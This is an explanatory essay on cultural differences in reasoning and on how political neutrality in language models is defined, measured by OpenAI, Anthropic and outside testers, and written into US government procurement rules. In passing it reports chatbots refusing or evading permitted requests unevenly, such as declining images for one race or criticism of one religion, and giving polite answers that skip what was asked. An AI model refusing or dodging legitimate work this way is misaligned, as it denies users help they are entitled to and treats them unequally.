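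A later article by some of the same researchers, *The Reasonable, the Rational, and the Good* (Grossmann, Kachhiyapatel and colleagues, 2025), connects these ideals with the sorting of drawings. The researchers showed 411 North Americans a target object and two groups. One group shared a single feature with the target, and the other resembled it overall. Participants chose overall resemblance more often when told to answer as a reasonable person would than as a rational person would. The effect was small, about an eighth of a standard deviation, but it was in the same direction as the supposed difference between East and West. The researchers also tested 697 Mandarin speakers in China, and report that both Chinese and Western participants treat rationality and reasonableness as distinct kinds of careful thought.

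Whether people want rational or reasonable judgment depends on the problem. In another of these studies, participants compared a rational and a reasonable candidate for the same job. When the job involved competing needs and many unknowns, such as being a doctor to a very mixed community, they judged the reasonable candidate more trustworthy 59 per cent of the time. When the job was clearly defined, such as choosing the most effective long-term treatment, they did so 44 per cent of the time. Oktar and Lombrozo similarly propose in *You Should Really Think This Through* that people have norms about how to make a decision, and that these norms depend on what the decision is about, such as choosing a romantic partner. The man could, without contradicting himself, want a rational answer about the care home's fees and a reasonable one about whether his mother should move there.

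### Deciding alone in twelve countries

Grossmann, Rudnev and colleagues (2025) made a much broader comparison in *Decision-making preferences for intuition, deliberation, friends or crowds*, studying 3,517 adults in 12 countries, including 118 people from two Indigenous communities in the Amazon. Participants read about everyday dilemmas, such as whether a farmer should help prepare a neighbour's field when his own harvest would suffer. For each, they chose among four ways of deciding: following a gut feeling, thinking it through alone, taking friends' advice, or taking the most common advice from strangers.

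In every society studied, people most often preferred to rely on their own intuition or deliberation, and considered this wisest. The preference was weaker where people defined themselves more by their relationships, but it did not reverse. This is better evidence of common ground than any comparison of two student groups. It doesn't show that people everywhere prefer logic to intuition, because both count as self-reliance in the main result.

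Participants were less accurate when asked what most people from their own culture would do. They expected friends' advice to be about as common as self-reliance. The aunt in Seoul may therefore be wrong about what other Koreans admire, even though she has lived among them all her life.

### Whether culture affects validity

Norenzayan and colleagues recount a conversation with a Kpelle man in West Africa that the psychologist Sylvia Scribner described in the 1970s. The man was told that all Kpelle men are rice farmers and that Mr Smith is not a rice farmer. When asked whether Mr Smith was a Kpelle man, he answered that he did not know Mr Smith and had never seen him.

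He declined to reason from premises that he could not check, which is often wise outside a classroom. This doesn't show that he used a different logic. His answer has a logical form: he speaks only about people he has met, he has not met Mr Smith, and so he won't speak about him.

A Korean student who found the argument about eagles more convincing than the one about penguins broke no rule of logic, because the researchers had asked how convincing the arguments were, and a valid argument can fail to convince. But a student who rejected a valid argument when asked whether its conclusion followed from its premises made a mistake. Norenzayan and colleagues think the students would have admitted this, since they applied the same standard correctly to arguments made of letters.

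The philosopher Stephen Stich has argued that ways of thinking have no value in themselves and that people should judge them as they judge tools. Norenzayan and colleagues draw on this view to recommend assessing reasoning by local standards and by the task at hand, while allowing criticism from outside. Judging reasoning by the task is easy to accept. If a rule is right only some of the time, a person who also considers resemblance can do better than one who always follows the rule. Analytic thinkers tend to blame a person's character for what circumstances caused, while holistic thinkers are more likely to believe afterwards that they saw an event coming. But people can discover these differences by checking which method gives more accurate answers, and that standard is not local to any culture. Stich's view is also about which habits of thought to adopt, and it leaves open which conclusions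 follow from which premises.

The history of logic also makes it hard to treat formal reasoning as a Western custom. Philosophers of the Nyaya school in ancient India set out arguments in five steps:

1. There is fire on the hill.
2. There is smoke on the hill.
3. Wherever there is smoke there is fire, as in a kitchen.
4. The hill is such a case.
5. So there is fire on the hill.

The Buddhist logician Dignaga, who lived around 500 CE, gave three conditions for a good reason. If someone infers from smoke that there is fire on a hill, the smoke must really be on the hill, must occur in some other place where there is fire, and must never occur where there is none. The argument depends mostly on the third condition, because a single case of smoke without fire would defeat it.

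The later Mohists, a Chinese school of the fourth and third centuries BCE, held that when two people disagree about whether an animal is an ox, their claims cannot both fit the animal. This is close to Aristotle's principle that a statement and its denial are never both true. In eleventh-century Persia, Avicenna extended Aristotle's logic of necessity and possibility.

Disputes about contradiction also occur within traditions. Some Buddhist philosophers considered whether a claim might be both true and false, or neither, as some modern non-classical logicians do. In Europe, Hegel made contradiction central to his account of how thought develops. Peng and Nisbett recognise a Western dialectical tradition, though they think it always aims to remove the contradiction in the end. A developer who builds a program to check proofs therefore doesn't impose a European habit on users in Delhi or Beijing,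 though one who decides that every family quarrel needs a winner may well impose a view about quarrels.

### Answers in Chinese and in English

Language models learn from text in many languages, so they might pick up different habits from each. Lu, Song and Zhang (2025) tested this in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI* by giving OpenAI's GPT and Baidu's Chinese model ERNIE psychological tests in Chinese and English. The models' answers in Chinese were more holistic and put more weight on a person's ties to others. GPT was also more likely to recommend advertisements that appealed to such ties when prompted in Chinese. Telling a model to answer as a Chinese person could also shift its answers.

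Sun and Wang (2025) tested eight models with more items and found almost no effect of language. The larger number of items matters. So does the larger number of models, because one company's training methods could produce an effect that other models don't share.

Suppose a test has ten questions, and a model's answers to two of them each rise by one point in Chinese because a translated word has a slightly different meaning. The average rises by 0.2 points. A researcher could measure that shift very precisely by repeating the same ten questions a thousand times, but would learn nothing about other questions. If the researcher added ninety questions and the model answered them identically in both languages, the average shift would fall to 0.02. The shift on the first test would then mostly reflect two translations rather than a different style of thought.

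A broader test can hide a real effect if many of the added questions have nothing to do with culture. Well-known tests and their published results may also be in models' training data, so a model that rates the argument about eagles as more convincing in Chinese could be repeating what psychologists have written about Chinese speakers. For now, the broader test is still the better guide, and users can't count on a model to reason more holistically just because they write in Chinese.

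### Which countries models resemble

Other researchers compare models' answers to surveys of values with those of people in many countries. Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural bias and cultural alignment of large language models*, found that five OpenAI models gave answers closest to those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. When they told the more recent models to answer as someone from a particular country, a method called cultural prompting, the match improved for 71 to 81 per cent of countries and territories.

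Bulté and Rigouts Terryn (2025) used a wider range of models in *LLMs and Cultural Values*. They put 63 survey questions to ten models in 11 languages, with and without asking them to answer from a particular country's point of view. The models' answers were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan, wherever the developers were based. Naming a country shifted the answers towards those of its people more than changing the language did, and doing both worked no better than naming the country in an English prompt. None of these methods eliminated the bias towards the same few countries.

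The two results are compatible, because a prompt can move a model's answers toward those of Moroccans and still leave them closer to Dutch answers than to Moroccan ones. Japan's place on the list also fits badly with a simple division between East and West.

The comparison of twelve countries suggests another weakness in cultural prompting. If people misjudge what others in their own culture prefer, much of what they write about their culture will contain the same mistake. A model trained on this writing and asked to answer as a typical Korean may then give the answer people expect of Koreans. Researchers can detect this only by comparing its answers with what Koreans say about themselves.

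These surveys measure values more than reasoning. A model whose answers about divorce match those of Dutch respondents might reason analytically or holistically, so the resemblance doesn't show how it would evaluate an argument.

### Averages and individuals

We can learn little about any one person in a country from the gap between a model's answers and the country's average. Since 1953, a Japanese survey has regularly asked people whether they prefer someone who acts harmoniously or someone who acts rationally. According to Buchtel and Norenzayan, the share preferring harmony ranged from 50 per cent in 1978 to 56 per cent in 1993. A chatbot that always favoured harmony would have suited the majority in 1993 but not the other 44 per cent.

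The rankings of logic overlap in the same way. Koreans ranked it almost a full place lower than Americans on average, but people within each group differed from one another by more than that. If the rankings roughly follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen American student would rank logic higher than a randomly chosen Korean student about two times in three.

A model can match a country's average answer exactly without matching the answer of anyone in that country. For example, if half the country rates divorce at 1 out of 10 and the other half rates it at 10, the average is 5.5.

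A mismatch still matters for a company with millions of users. If a model's unprompted answers are far from a country's average, people there will probably have to correct or ignore its advice more often than people elsewhere. The mismatch also gives researchers a reason to examine which texts and raters shaped the model.

A difference between a model's answers and the national average does not show that the model's answers are false or that the average is right. Most people in a country can be wrong about how often patients with dementia fall, and a majority opinion does not settle whether a daughter should give up her job to look after her mother.

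Some developers respond to such disagreement by having a model present several views. Whatever approach they choose, a user's language is weak evidence of what he wants. If the man writes in Korean, the chatbot should answer in Korean, but it would have to ask whether his family wants a verdict or a compromise.

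## How neutrality is defined and measured in language models

Neutrality means not favouring one side of a dispute. A chatbot tries to be neutral when it presents several views of a family quarrel. Neutrality differs from objectivity, because an undistorted answer can still help one side. An accurate report that an election was fair, for example, helps the winner. Developers who want a neutral model also have to choose whether to judge its neutrality by the rules it follows, their own intentions, or its effects on users.

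### Procedure, aim and effect

The philosopher John Rawls drew these distinctions in *Political Liberalism* (1993), which asks how a state should treat citizens who disagree about religion and morality:

- Neutrality of procedure: people can justify the procedure without appealing to moral values, or by appealing only to values such as impartiality and consistency.
- Neutrality of aim: the state does not intend to favour any one view of how to live.
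- Neutrality of effect: the state's actions do not in fact make any such view more or less popular.

Rawls thought neutrality of effect impossible. If a state requires schools to teach children that the law allows them to leave their religion, strict sects will probably lose more members than relaxed ones, even though the state may not intend to weaken any religion. Dropping the lesson would help the strict sects keep members. Dai and Xiao (2025) recount in *Embracing Contradiction*, a defence of using conflicting measures to evaluate AI, that Rawls also considered it futile to try to counteract such influence. He accepted neutrality of aim as a goal for the state, but did not claim that his own theory was neutral in procedure, since its principles of justice are moral.

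The same difficulty with effects arises for chatbots. A developer who doesn't want to change anybody's mind might have a chatbot give each side of every question one paragraph. In a town where nearly everyone takes in their ageing parents, the chatbot would still mostly spread the idea of not taking them in.

Joseph Raz accepted that complete neutrality is out of reach, but wrote in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". A teacher who calls on boys twice as often as girls is further from neutral than one who calls on eleven boys for every ten girls. Raz did not think governments should aim for neutrality, because he believed they may promote good ways of life, so his remark supports measuring neutrality but not pursuing it. Anyone measuring it also has to decide what to measure, since a teacher who calls on boys and girls equally may still spend longer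 on the boys' answers.

### Neutrality relative to an aim

In *Algorithmic neutrality*, Phillips-Brown (2023) defines an algorithm as neutral only if values outside its aim play no role in how it delivers its results. The aim of a search engine, for example, is to return relevant results. In 2006 Google changed its search algorithm, and the price-comparison site Foundem fell from the top three results to the 70s. The European Union later fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service over competitors, including Foundem. If Google's financial interests influenced the rankings, its search engine was not neutral by this definition.

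Phillips-Brown argues that no search engine can be completely neutral. Suppose one page explains in detail how hurricanes form, and another briefly describes Hurricane Katrina. The first is more informative, but the second covers a more prominent example. A child who is simply curious about hurricanes has no purpose that determines which matters more, so the engine must use some other value to rank the pages.

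In such cases, the outside value supplements relevance. An outside value overrides relevance if it puts a less relevant page above a more relevant one. Only supplementing is unavoidable, so people can still reasonably object to overriding, or to the particular values that break ties. Overriding can also be right, as when a search engine hides child pornography from people looking for it. Phillips-Brown therefore calls neutrality a false ideal. He also calls it a "faulty shield" for companies, because claiming to be neutral does not show that a company's choices are good or fair.

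His account does allow for local neutrality, which excludes only values of a certain kind, such as political ones. Local neutrality still permits some kinds of favouritism. If a search engine gives a lot of weight to prominence, a little-known party will rank low even if nobody at the company meant to harm it. The party can fairly complain that another weighting would have been just as faithful to relevance, unless its pages are less relevant on every weighting.

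The definition is harder to apply to chatbots because their aim is less settled. Consoling a worried son introduces an outside value if the chatbot's aim is to inform, but may serve its aim if that aim is to help. Phillips-Brown notes that the choice of aim can itself favour some groups, even if nobody intends it.

### The case against complete neutrality

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model cannot be completely neutral, for several reasons. Neutrality rests on values such as tolerance, so anyone who adopts it already prefers some viewpoints to others. Moderate views are also political positions, so the middle of the political spectrum is not neutral. Saying nothing tends to favour the stronger side. Nobody can fully verify neutrality, since effects are uncertain and intentions are hidden. Models also learn from people with biases,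 and because model outputs vary randomly, a model could be neutral on average but one-sided in a particular answer.

Not all of these reasons support the title's full claim. The first shows that neutrality is value-laden, but a referee can value fair play without favouring a team. Fisher and colleagues concede that a form of neutrality may be possible for people who accept such values. The point about moderates refutes the idea that neutrality means centrism, but a chatbot can describe left-wing, right-wing and moderate views without adopting any of them. The argument about silence concerns effects, so it does not refute a developer's promise of neutrality of aim alone. Being hard to verify does not make neutrality impossible. Together, the reasons do refute any company's claim to be neutral in every sense.

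Fisher and colleagues still consider partial neutrality worth pursuing, and they cite Raz in support. They propose eight ways to approximate it. Four concern a single answer:

- Refusal: the model declines to answer.
- Avoidance: it gives related information without answering the question.
- Reasonable pluralism: it presents all the reasonable views.
- Output transparency: it may take a side, but labels the answer as one-sided.

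Three concern the behaviour of a whole system:

- Uniform neutrality: it treats all users and comparable topics alike.
- Reflective neutrality: it mirrors each user's own leanings.
- System transparency: the developer tells users about the system's known biases.

The last, neutrality through diversity, concerns the range of systems available. Each system may be one-sided, as newspapers often are, provided people can compare the systems or choose between them.

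### One question, several neutral answers

Suppose an engineer in Canada asks a chatbot whether she should quit her job to care for her father in the Philippines, who has had a stroke. Her brother lives near him and provides most of his care. Each approach below could arguably be called neutral.

| Approach | What the chatbot answers | What it omits | Whom it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | It can't advise on family decisions. | Everything, including facts about strokes | Whoever benefits if nothing changes, probably not her brother |
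| Avoidance | Many people need help with washing and dressing after a stroke. | Whether this gives her a duty to go home | Her father, because his needs are all it mentions |
| Reasonable pluralism | Some people think children owe their parents care in person, while others think that money or regular visits can be enough. | Which view has better reasons behind it, and any view the developer considers unreasonable | People with unpopular views, which get as much space as popular ones |
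| Output transparency | She should stay and pay for a carer, but this advice puts a high value on independence. | Most of the case for going home | People who value independence as highly |
| Reflective neutrality | She has said that family comes first, so she should go home. | Reasons to question what she already believes | Her present inclination, and her brother if she follows it |

Refusal seems the most cautious approach, but it helps her least. Avoidance can influence her without appearing to, because a true statement about her father's needs may sound like a recommendation. Pluralism gives her the most to think about, but a long list of views may not make it easier for her to act.

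Uniform neutrality would restrict all these answers, because the chatbot would have to tell a son the same thing as a daughter. In a family that expects more of daughters, this would favour the daughter over her brother. Uniform neutrality conflicts with reflective neutrality, which would give a traditional user and a modern one different advice. The daughter could also ask two chatbots with opposite leanings, but she would need to know what those leanings were. Fisher and colleagues suggest a "political nutrition label" for each system, modelled on food labels.

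Developers also have to decide which questions call for neutrality. Fisher and colleagues tested models from 2024 and early 2025 against the approach they considered best for each type of question. The researchers wanted models to give several views on disputed policies but a direct answer on universal human rights. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave several views in 69 per cent of its answers about rights, which counted against it. Someone who considers those rights a Western political programme would have counted these answers in its favour.

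### What counts as balance

Even pluralism requires a rule for how much space each view gets. Phillips-Brown describes a newspaper that can interview only one of six presidential candidates, two Democrats and four Republicans, and decides to pick at random. If it draws from all six names, the chance of interviewing a Democrat is one in three. If it first tosses a coin to choose the party, that chance rises to one in two, but each Democrat is then twice as likely to be picked as each Republican. Because the parties have different numbers of candidates, the newspaper cannot be neutral both between candidates and between parties.

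Similarly, the balance of a 600-word answer to the engineer depends on the baseline. The survey figures in this table are invented.

| Baseline | Words for going home | Words for staying |
|---|---|---|
| Equal space for each side | 300 | 300 |
| Public opinion in the Philippines (80 per cent think she should go) | 480 | 120 |
| Public opinion in Canada (30 per cent think she should go) | 180 | 420 |
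| Expert agreement (90 per cent of stroke specialists think a trained carer would do as well) | 60 | 540 |

The specialists know how patients recover, but not what a daughter owes her father, which is the question the public answered. Expert agreement is the best of these baselines for the medical part of the answer, where giving every view equal space could make a fringe opinion look respectable. It is a poor baseline for the moral part because there is no agreement on who the experts are. Using public opinion also requires choosing whose opinions to count.

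Giving both sides equal space can be controversial on moral questions too. According to Jewish World Review's *AI politically biased*, Google's Gemini presented both sides when a tester asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for resources. None of the other models offered an argument for conquest. Whether Gemini was more neutral or just worse at recognising an unreasonable view depends on whether the case for conquest is reasonable enough to include.

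Some researchers measure slant by asking the public to judge it. Harrison (2025) reports a Stanford study in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in popular models' answers on contentious topics. This agreement makes it less likely that the perception was merely partisan. But if most people are mistaken about a fact, a correct answer will seem slanted to members of both parties.

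### OpenAI's measure of bias

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five questions: neutral, mildly liberal, mildly conservative, emotionally charged liberal, and emotionally charged conservative. OpenAI took the topics from the main US parties' platforms and from cultural issues such as parenting.

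GPT-5 thinking, one of OpenAI's own models, then graded each answer for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political language
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully when the user has not asked for that
- refusing a political question without good reason

Scores run from 0 to 1, with lower scores indicating less bias. The two older models tested, o3 and GPT-4o, had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107. OpenAI reports that its GPT-5 models reduced bias by about 30 per cent. Even the reference answers, which OpenAI created to illustrate objectivity, did not score zero. The models did well on neutral and mild questions but worse on charged ones, and charged liberal questions affected them more than charged conservative ones.

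That last result depends on whether the opposing questions were equally charged. On immigration, the liberal version refers to "racist border militarization" and dying children, while the conservative one claims that "our country is being invaded" and asks why the army isn't at the border. Nobody can measure precisely which is more provocative, so the result might reflect the models' leanings or just stronger wording on one side.

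OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01 per cent of all ChatGPT's answers show signs of political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so this figure is a poor measure of bias in the ones that do. If one answer in a hundred were political, 0.01 per cent of all answers would be 1 per cent of the political ones.

Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, argues that the details of OpenAI's test do not match the company's talk of objectivity. The test's list of five faults partly supports him. The first two concern how the model treats the user, and none is factual error, so a chatbot could avoid all five and still get its facts wrong.

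### Anthropic's measure of even-handedness

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025) describes a test that compares answers to paired requests, in which users with opposing views ask for similar help, such as a persuasive essay for each party's health policy. The test uses 1,350 pairs, covering nine kinds of task and 150 topics from US politics. Each topic counts equally in the final score, regardless of how much voters care about it.

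Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation* publishes its prompts and grading instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 compares the two answers in each pair and grades the first as better, the second as better, or the two as similarly helpful. A pair counts as even-handed if the grader assigns "similarly helpful" a probability of at least one half. Anthropic separately measures how often a model refuses and how often it acknowledges opposing arguments.

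Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97 per cent of pairs, Grok 4 in 96, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94, GPT-5 in 89 and Llama 4 in 66. Anthropic regards the first four as similar. The percentages do not show which side the uneven pairs favoured, so a model that gave liberals the better essay in every uneven pair could score the same as one that favoured each side equally often.

The models also differed in their background instructions. Claude, Grok and Llama ran with their companies' usual instructions, which in Claude's case tell it to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without such instructions. Anthropic found that instructions like these can noticeably change the results, so the ranking may partly reflect them rather than the models themselves.

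Because Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded its own answers, Anthropic had other models grade a sample. GPT-5 agreed with it on 92 per cent of pairs, but much of that agreement could be due to chance because most pairs were even-handed. Two graders who each labelled 90 per cent of pairs even-handed at random would agree 82 per cent of the time. Corrected for chance, the models' agreement was a moderate 0.55, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85 per cent of pairs, so they don't provide a much firmer standard.

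The graders differed most over Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked, while Claude graded such pairs as failures. Llama's low score therefore depends partly on whether a polite evasion counts as unequal treatment.

Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) scored Claude Opus 4.7 at 95 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 96 per cent. The company was also working with three outside organisations on a broader review of how its models handle free expression, including political conversations.

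### Tests by outsiders

Researchers who made other choices got much less favourable results. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) paired subjects such as Obama and Reagan, or socialism and capitalism, then asked models to argue for and against each one. One score measures whether the model used similar rhetoric for both subjects in a pair. GPT-5.5 got 38 per cent on this score and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 40.5 per cent.

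In one example, GPT-5.5 wrote a long criticism of Christianity but declined to attack Islam as a whole, offering instead to criticise particular doctrines or movements. Phan and colleagues count this as bias because they treat the two religions as counterparts. Some could object that Muslims are a small minority in the United States, so the same attack may do them more harm. Others would reply that a critic of any religion deserves the same help. A grader cannot settle this disagreement because the researchers already took a position on it when they paired the two religions.

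The second score is called helpfulness consistency, but it measures the average helpfulness of the answers. If the three possible grades count as 0, 50 and 100, a model that fully helps one side and refuses the other scores 50, the same as a model that partly helps both. The score is useful mainly for catching models that are equally evasive with both sides.

The Washington Post tested six chatbots in June 2026. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both perspectives in 93 per cent of cases and that GPT-5.5 gave the most skewed answers. According to AInauten's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026), a second-hand summary, GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 per cent of its answers, and the Post limited answers to 30 words. That limit leaves little room for a second side, although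 Gemini usually included one. A model can mention both sides and still write more warmly about one, so tests of coverage and tests of rhetoric can give different results. Gemini and GPT-5.5 were far apart in the Post's test but almost level on Phan and colleagues' measure of rhetoric.

The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) describes a study in which researchers asked models to take positions on statements from Danish candidate tests, which voters use to compare their views with politicians'. The researchers concluded that people should not use chatbots for political advice. Such tests reveal leanings, but a commenter on *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* points out that a model may compensate for them in realistic conversations. The commenter also asks whether a model that scored in the exact middle would be neutral or biased towards centrism.

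*Poli-Bias* (2026) compares how models treat different countries in pairs of legally equivalent conflicts. Two Qwen models rejected the premise for only one country in 22 and 14 per cent of pairs, compared with at most 3 per cent for the other models. Leaving out pairs with refusals or rejected premises made both Qwen models look much more even-handed, so testers have to decide whether to count those pairs.

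A composite score that combines bias with other faults can be mistaken for a measure of bias alone. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a study in which four chatbots' answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources 90 per cent of the time. The share of biased answers could be lower, because an answer could fail for a factual error or a poor source alone.

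### What an imperfect measure can do

All these measures depend on choices about topics, pairs and graders. Testers who keep those choices fixed can still tell whether a new model is more one-sided than the last by that standard. If they also publish the choices, as Anthropic did, critics can change one and see whether the result changes. Ruth Appel worked on both Anthropic's test and the article with Fisher, so at least one researcher who considers full neutrality impossible thinks it is worth measuring how close a model comes.

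Phan and colleagues also trained a small Qwen model to do better on their measures, using about 500 prompts for each. Its score for similar rhetoric rose from 21 to 62 per cent, and its helpfulness score from 52 to 95. They used Gemini 3.1 Pro as the grader in training and GPT-5.5 in the final test, to reduce the risk that the model had merely learned to suit one grader. On a separate test, the trained model also came closer to valuing the lives of people from different racial groups equally. This is good evidence that the training had a wider effect, though the two AI graders may share the same blind spots.

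Dai and Xiao recommend keeping several measures of neutrality even when no model can satisfy them all. Each measure reflects what some people mean by neutrality, so dropping one ignores those people. Dai and Xiao also argue that a model trained on conflicting measures is less able to exploit the flaws of any single one. Using several measures makes disagreements visible, but a developer still has to choose between two candidate models when each scores better on a different measure.

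Testers can also detect some unequal treatment without agreeing on the right answer. For example, a chatbot might tell daughters, but not sons, to give up their jobs for a parent. A test based on American party platforms might miss this, but a tester could check for it by sending the same question many times, changing only whether a son or a daughter was asking, and comparing the advice.

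## Who decides what counts as neutral

A rule that requires neutrality depends on someone's definition of it. Governments, companies, groups of citizens and individual users have all tried to define it for language models. They differ in what entitles them to decide, whom they leave out, and what anyone can do when they get it wrong. The US government's attempt is unusually easy to follow because officials rewrote the same requirement several times in fifteen months.

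### The American order of July 2025

On 23 July 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14319, which appeared in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). It directs the heads of federal agencies to buy only language models that developers have built according to two "Unbiased AI Principles":

- Truth-seeking: models must answer factual questions truthfully, put "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" first, and admit doubt when good evidence is missing or conflicting.
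- Ideological neutrality: models must be nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate answers "in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into the answers, unless the user asked for those judgments or can readily see them.

The only ideology the order names is diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), a term for policies meant to improve the treatment and representation of groups such as women and racial minorities. According to the order, DEI in AI includes suppressing or distorting facts about race or sex, manipulating how races and sexes appear in a model's output, and discriminating by race or sex. The order also lists "incorporation of concepts like critical race theory, transgenderism, unconscious bias, intersectionality, and systemic racism".

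This definition combines faults that almost anyone would reject with ideas that people dispute. A model that distorts facts about sex is inaccurate whatever its makers' politics. But psychologists who study unconscious bias disagree about how well their tests measure it and how much it affects behaviour. A model's answers could be truth-seeking if they accurately reported this research, including its weaknesses, yet a strict official might object that the model had incorporated the concept. The principle supports a more lenient reading, because it forbids manipulating answers but doesn't forbid discussing an idea. A company that wants to sell to the government has to guess which reading an agency will adopt.

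The order cites three incidents without naming the companies. One model changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings in pictures. Another refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements but made them for other races. In the third, a model answered that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. The altered pictures match those from Google's Gemini in February 2024. Google paused Gemini's generation of images of people and admitted that its attempt to show a range of people had gone wrong in cases where a range made no sense.

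These incidents have less in common than the order suggests. Depicting a Founding Father as a woman is a factual error, at least if the user wanted a historical picture. Fulfilling a request about one race and refusing the same request about another is unequal treatment, which a tester can detect by changing one word in the request. The answer about the apocalypse is a moral judgment. Nearly everyone would reject it because they think millions of lives matter more than an insult, not because it contradicts any fact, so a developer needs a better value judgment to correct it.

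### From an order to a contract

The order left the details to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees the agencies for the president. Its director set them out on 11 December in memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). He repeated both principles but dropped the words "such as DEI". Agencies had to put the principles into new contracts, and by 11 March 2026 they had to give their staff a way to report answers that violate them. In May the Department of Energy (2026) issued its own guidance on how to do this.

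Under the memorandum, a vendor must supply at least an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, guidance for users, and a way for users to complain. If the planned use calls for more, as with a chatbot for the public, an agency may also request the hidden instructions the model receives, the kinds of output that filters block, and the results of bias tests. Vought's example of such a test is paired prompts on political topics, the method Anthropic uses.

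The memorandum doesn't define "ideological dogmas" or set a passing score. Vendors describe what they have done, and officials judge whether it is enough. This follows the order's instruction to avoid being too prescriptive, and it means agencies don't all have to adopt the same contestable test. It also means two officials can reach opposite conclusions from the same documents.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the federal government, then wrote its own contract clause. It published two drafts for comment before issuing the final version on 28 September 2026.

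| Text | Ideology named | Vendor's duty | Ban on building in ideological judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, July 2025 | DEI | Comply with the principles | Yes, unless the user asked for them or can see them |
| OMB memorandum, December 2025 | None | Comply with the principles | The same |
| GSA draft, March 2026 | DEI | Make "commercial efforts" to comply | Yes, with no exception |
| GSA draft, June 2026 | None | "Ensure" compliance | Yes, with a list of forbidden methods |
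| Final GSA clause, September 2026 | None | Make "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity | No |

The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), was in one way stricter than the order it was meant to carry out, because it omitted the order's exception allowing vendors to build in judgments they openly disclosed. The draft also allowed the government to test a model at any time without revealing its questions or methods. Secrecy is useful because a developer who knows the questions can train a model to pass. But a vendor who fails a secret test can't find out whether the test compared equivalent cases. An agency could reduce this problem by publishing old questions once it has replaced them.

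Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* points out that the June draft dropped the reference to DEI but made the duty stricter by requiring vendors to "ensure" compliance. That standard is hard to meet when a program's answers vary. If one answer in 10,000 contained a partisan judgment and an agency's staff asked a million questions a year, the vendor would break its contract about a hundred times a year. The draft did give vendors some protection, since the government would have to provide written notice and a chance to correct the fault before ending a contract for cause, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). Comments from firms including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still contained complaints about the principles and the possible exclusion of open-source AI, according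 to Will's *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026).

The final clause mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles". Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) describes its replacement as a single obligation to use reasonable efforts to make the model prioritise "accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity". This keeps a weaker form of the requirement to be truthful but removes the duty to be neutral.

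The GSA's clause for new AI contracts lets the government test models for neutrality. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* quotes the government's right to assess a model for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content, and other factors determined by the Government". The government may also suspend use of the model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the vendor had dealt with the problem. If the government ends a contract for cause, the vendor's liability for the cost of removing the model is capped at 25 per cent of the order. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026, and MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that formal rulemaking will follow, with another round of public comment.

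### What the test would have to decide

Suppose an agency buys a chatbot to answer families' questions about care for ageing veterans. A daughter asks which forms she needs, and the chatbot adds that people who rely on the state for care weaken their families. That remark is unsolicited and ideological, so a tester could easily flag it.

She then asks why her father has waited so long for a place, and the chatbot mentions a lack of public money. An opponent of higher spending might call this ideology, while a supporter might call it a fact about the budget and object if the chatbot left it out. The word "unsolicited" doesn't settle the matter, because she asked for causes. Evidence about waiting times would help, but testers would still have to decide which explanations count as ideological when the evidence is mixed, and the clause leaves that decision to the government.

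### The Pentagon's version

The Pentagon issued guidance on 20 October 2026, the day after GSA's clause took effect, and kept the principles that GSA had mostly removed. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reports that John Tenaglia, a senior procurement official, sent buyers three templates for choosing which documents to demand, inviting bids and writing the contract. Tenaglia said compliance with the president's order was mandatory but let each part of the department adapt the wording to its purchases. A company that sells one model to two agencies may therefore owe one of them reasonable efforts at accuracy and the other full ideological neutrality.

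A contractor who receives written notice of an apparent violation has 15 business days to respond. According to MeriTalk, the guidance makes compliance a material term of the contract, so the department can act against a contractor who refuses to correct a fault. The contractor can defend the model's answer, but the department that sent the notice also judges the reply. Small firms may find this hardest, because a reseller often knows little about how the developer trained the model. Lyskawa (2026), in *DOD's New AI Procurement Guidance Could Stifle Competition*, reports that officials could apply the broad wording unevenly and deter smaller contractors.

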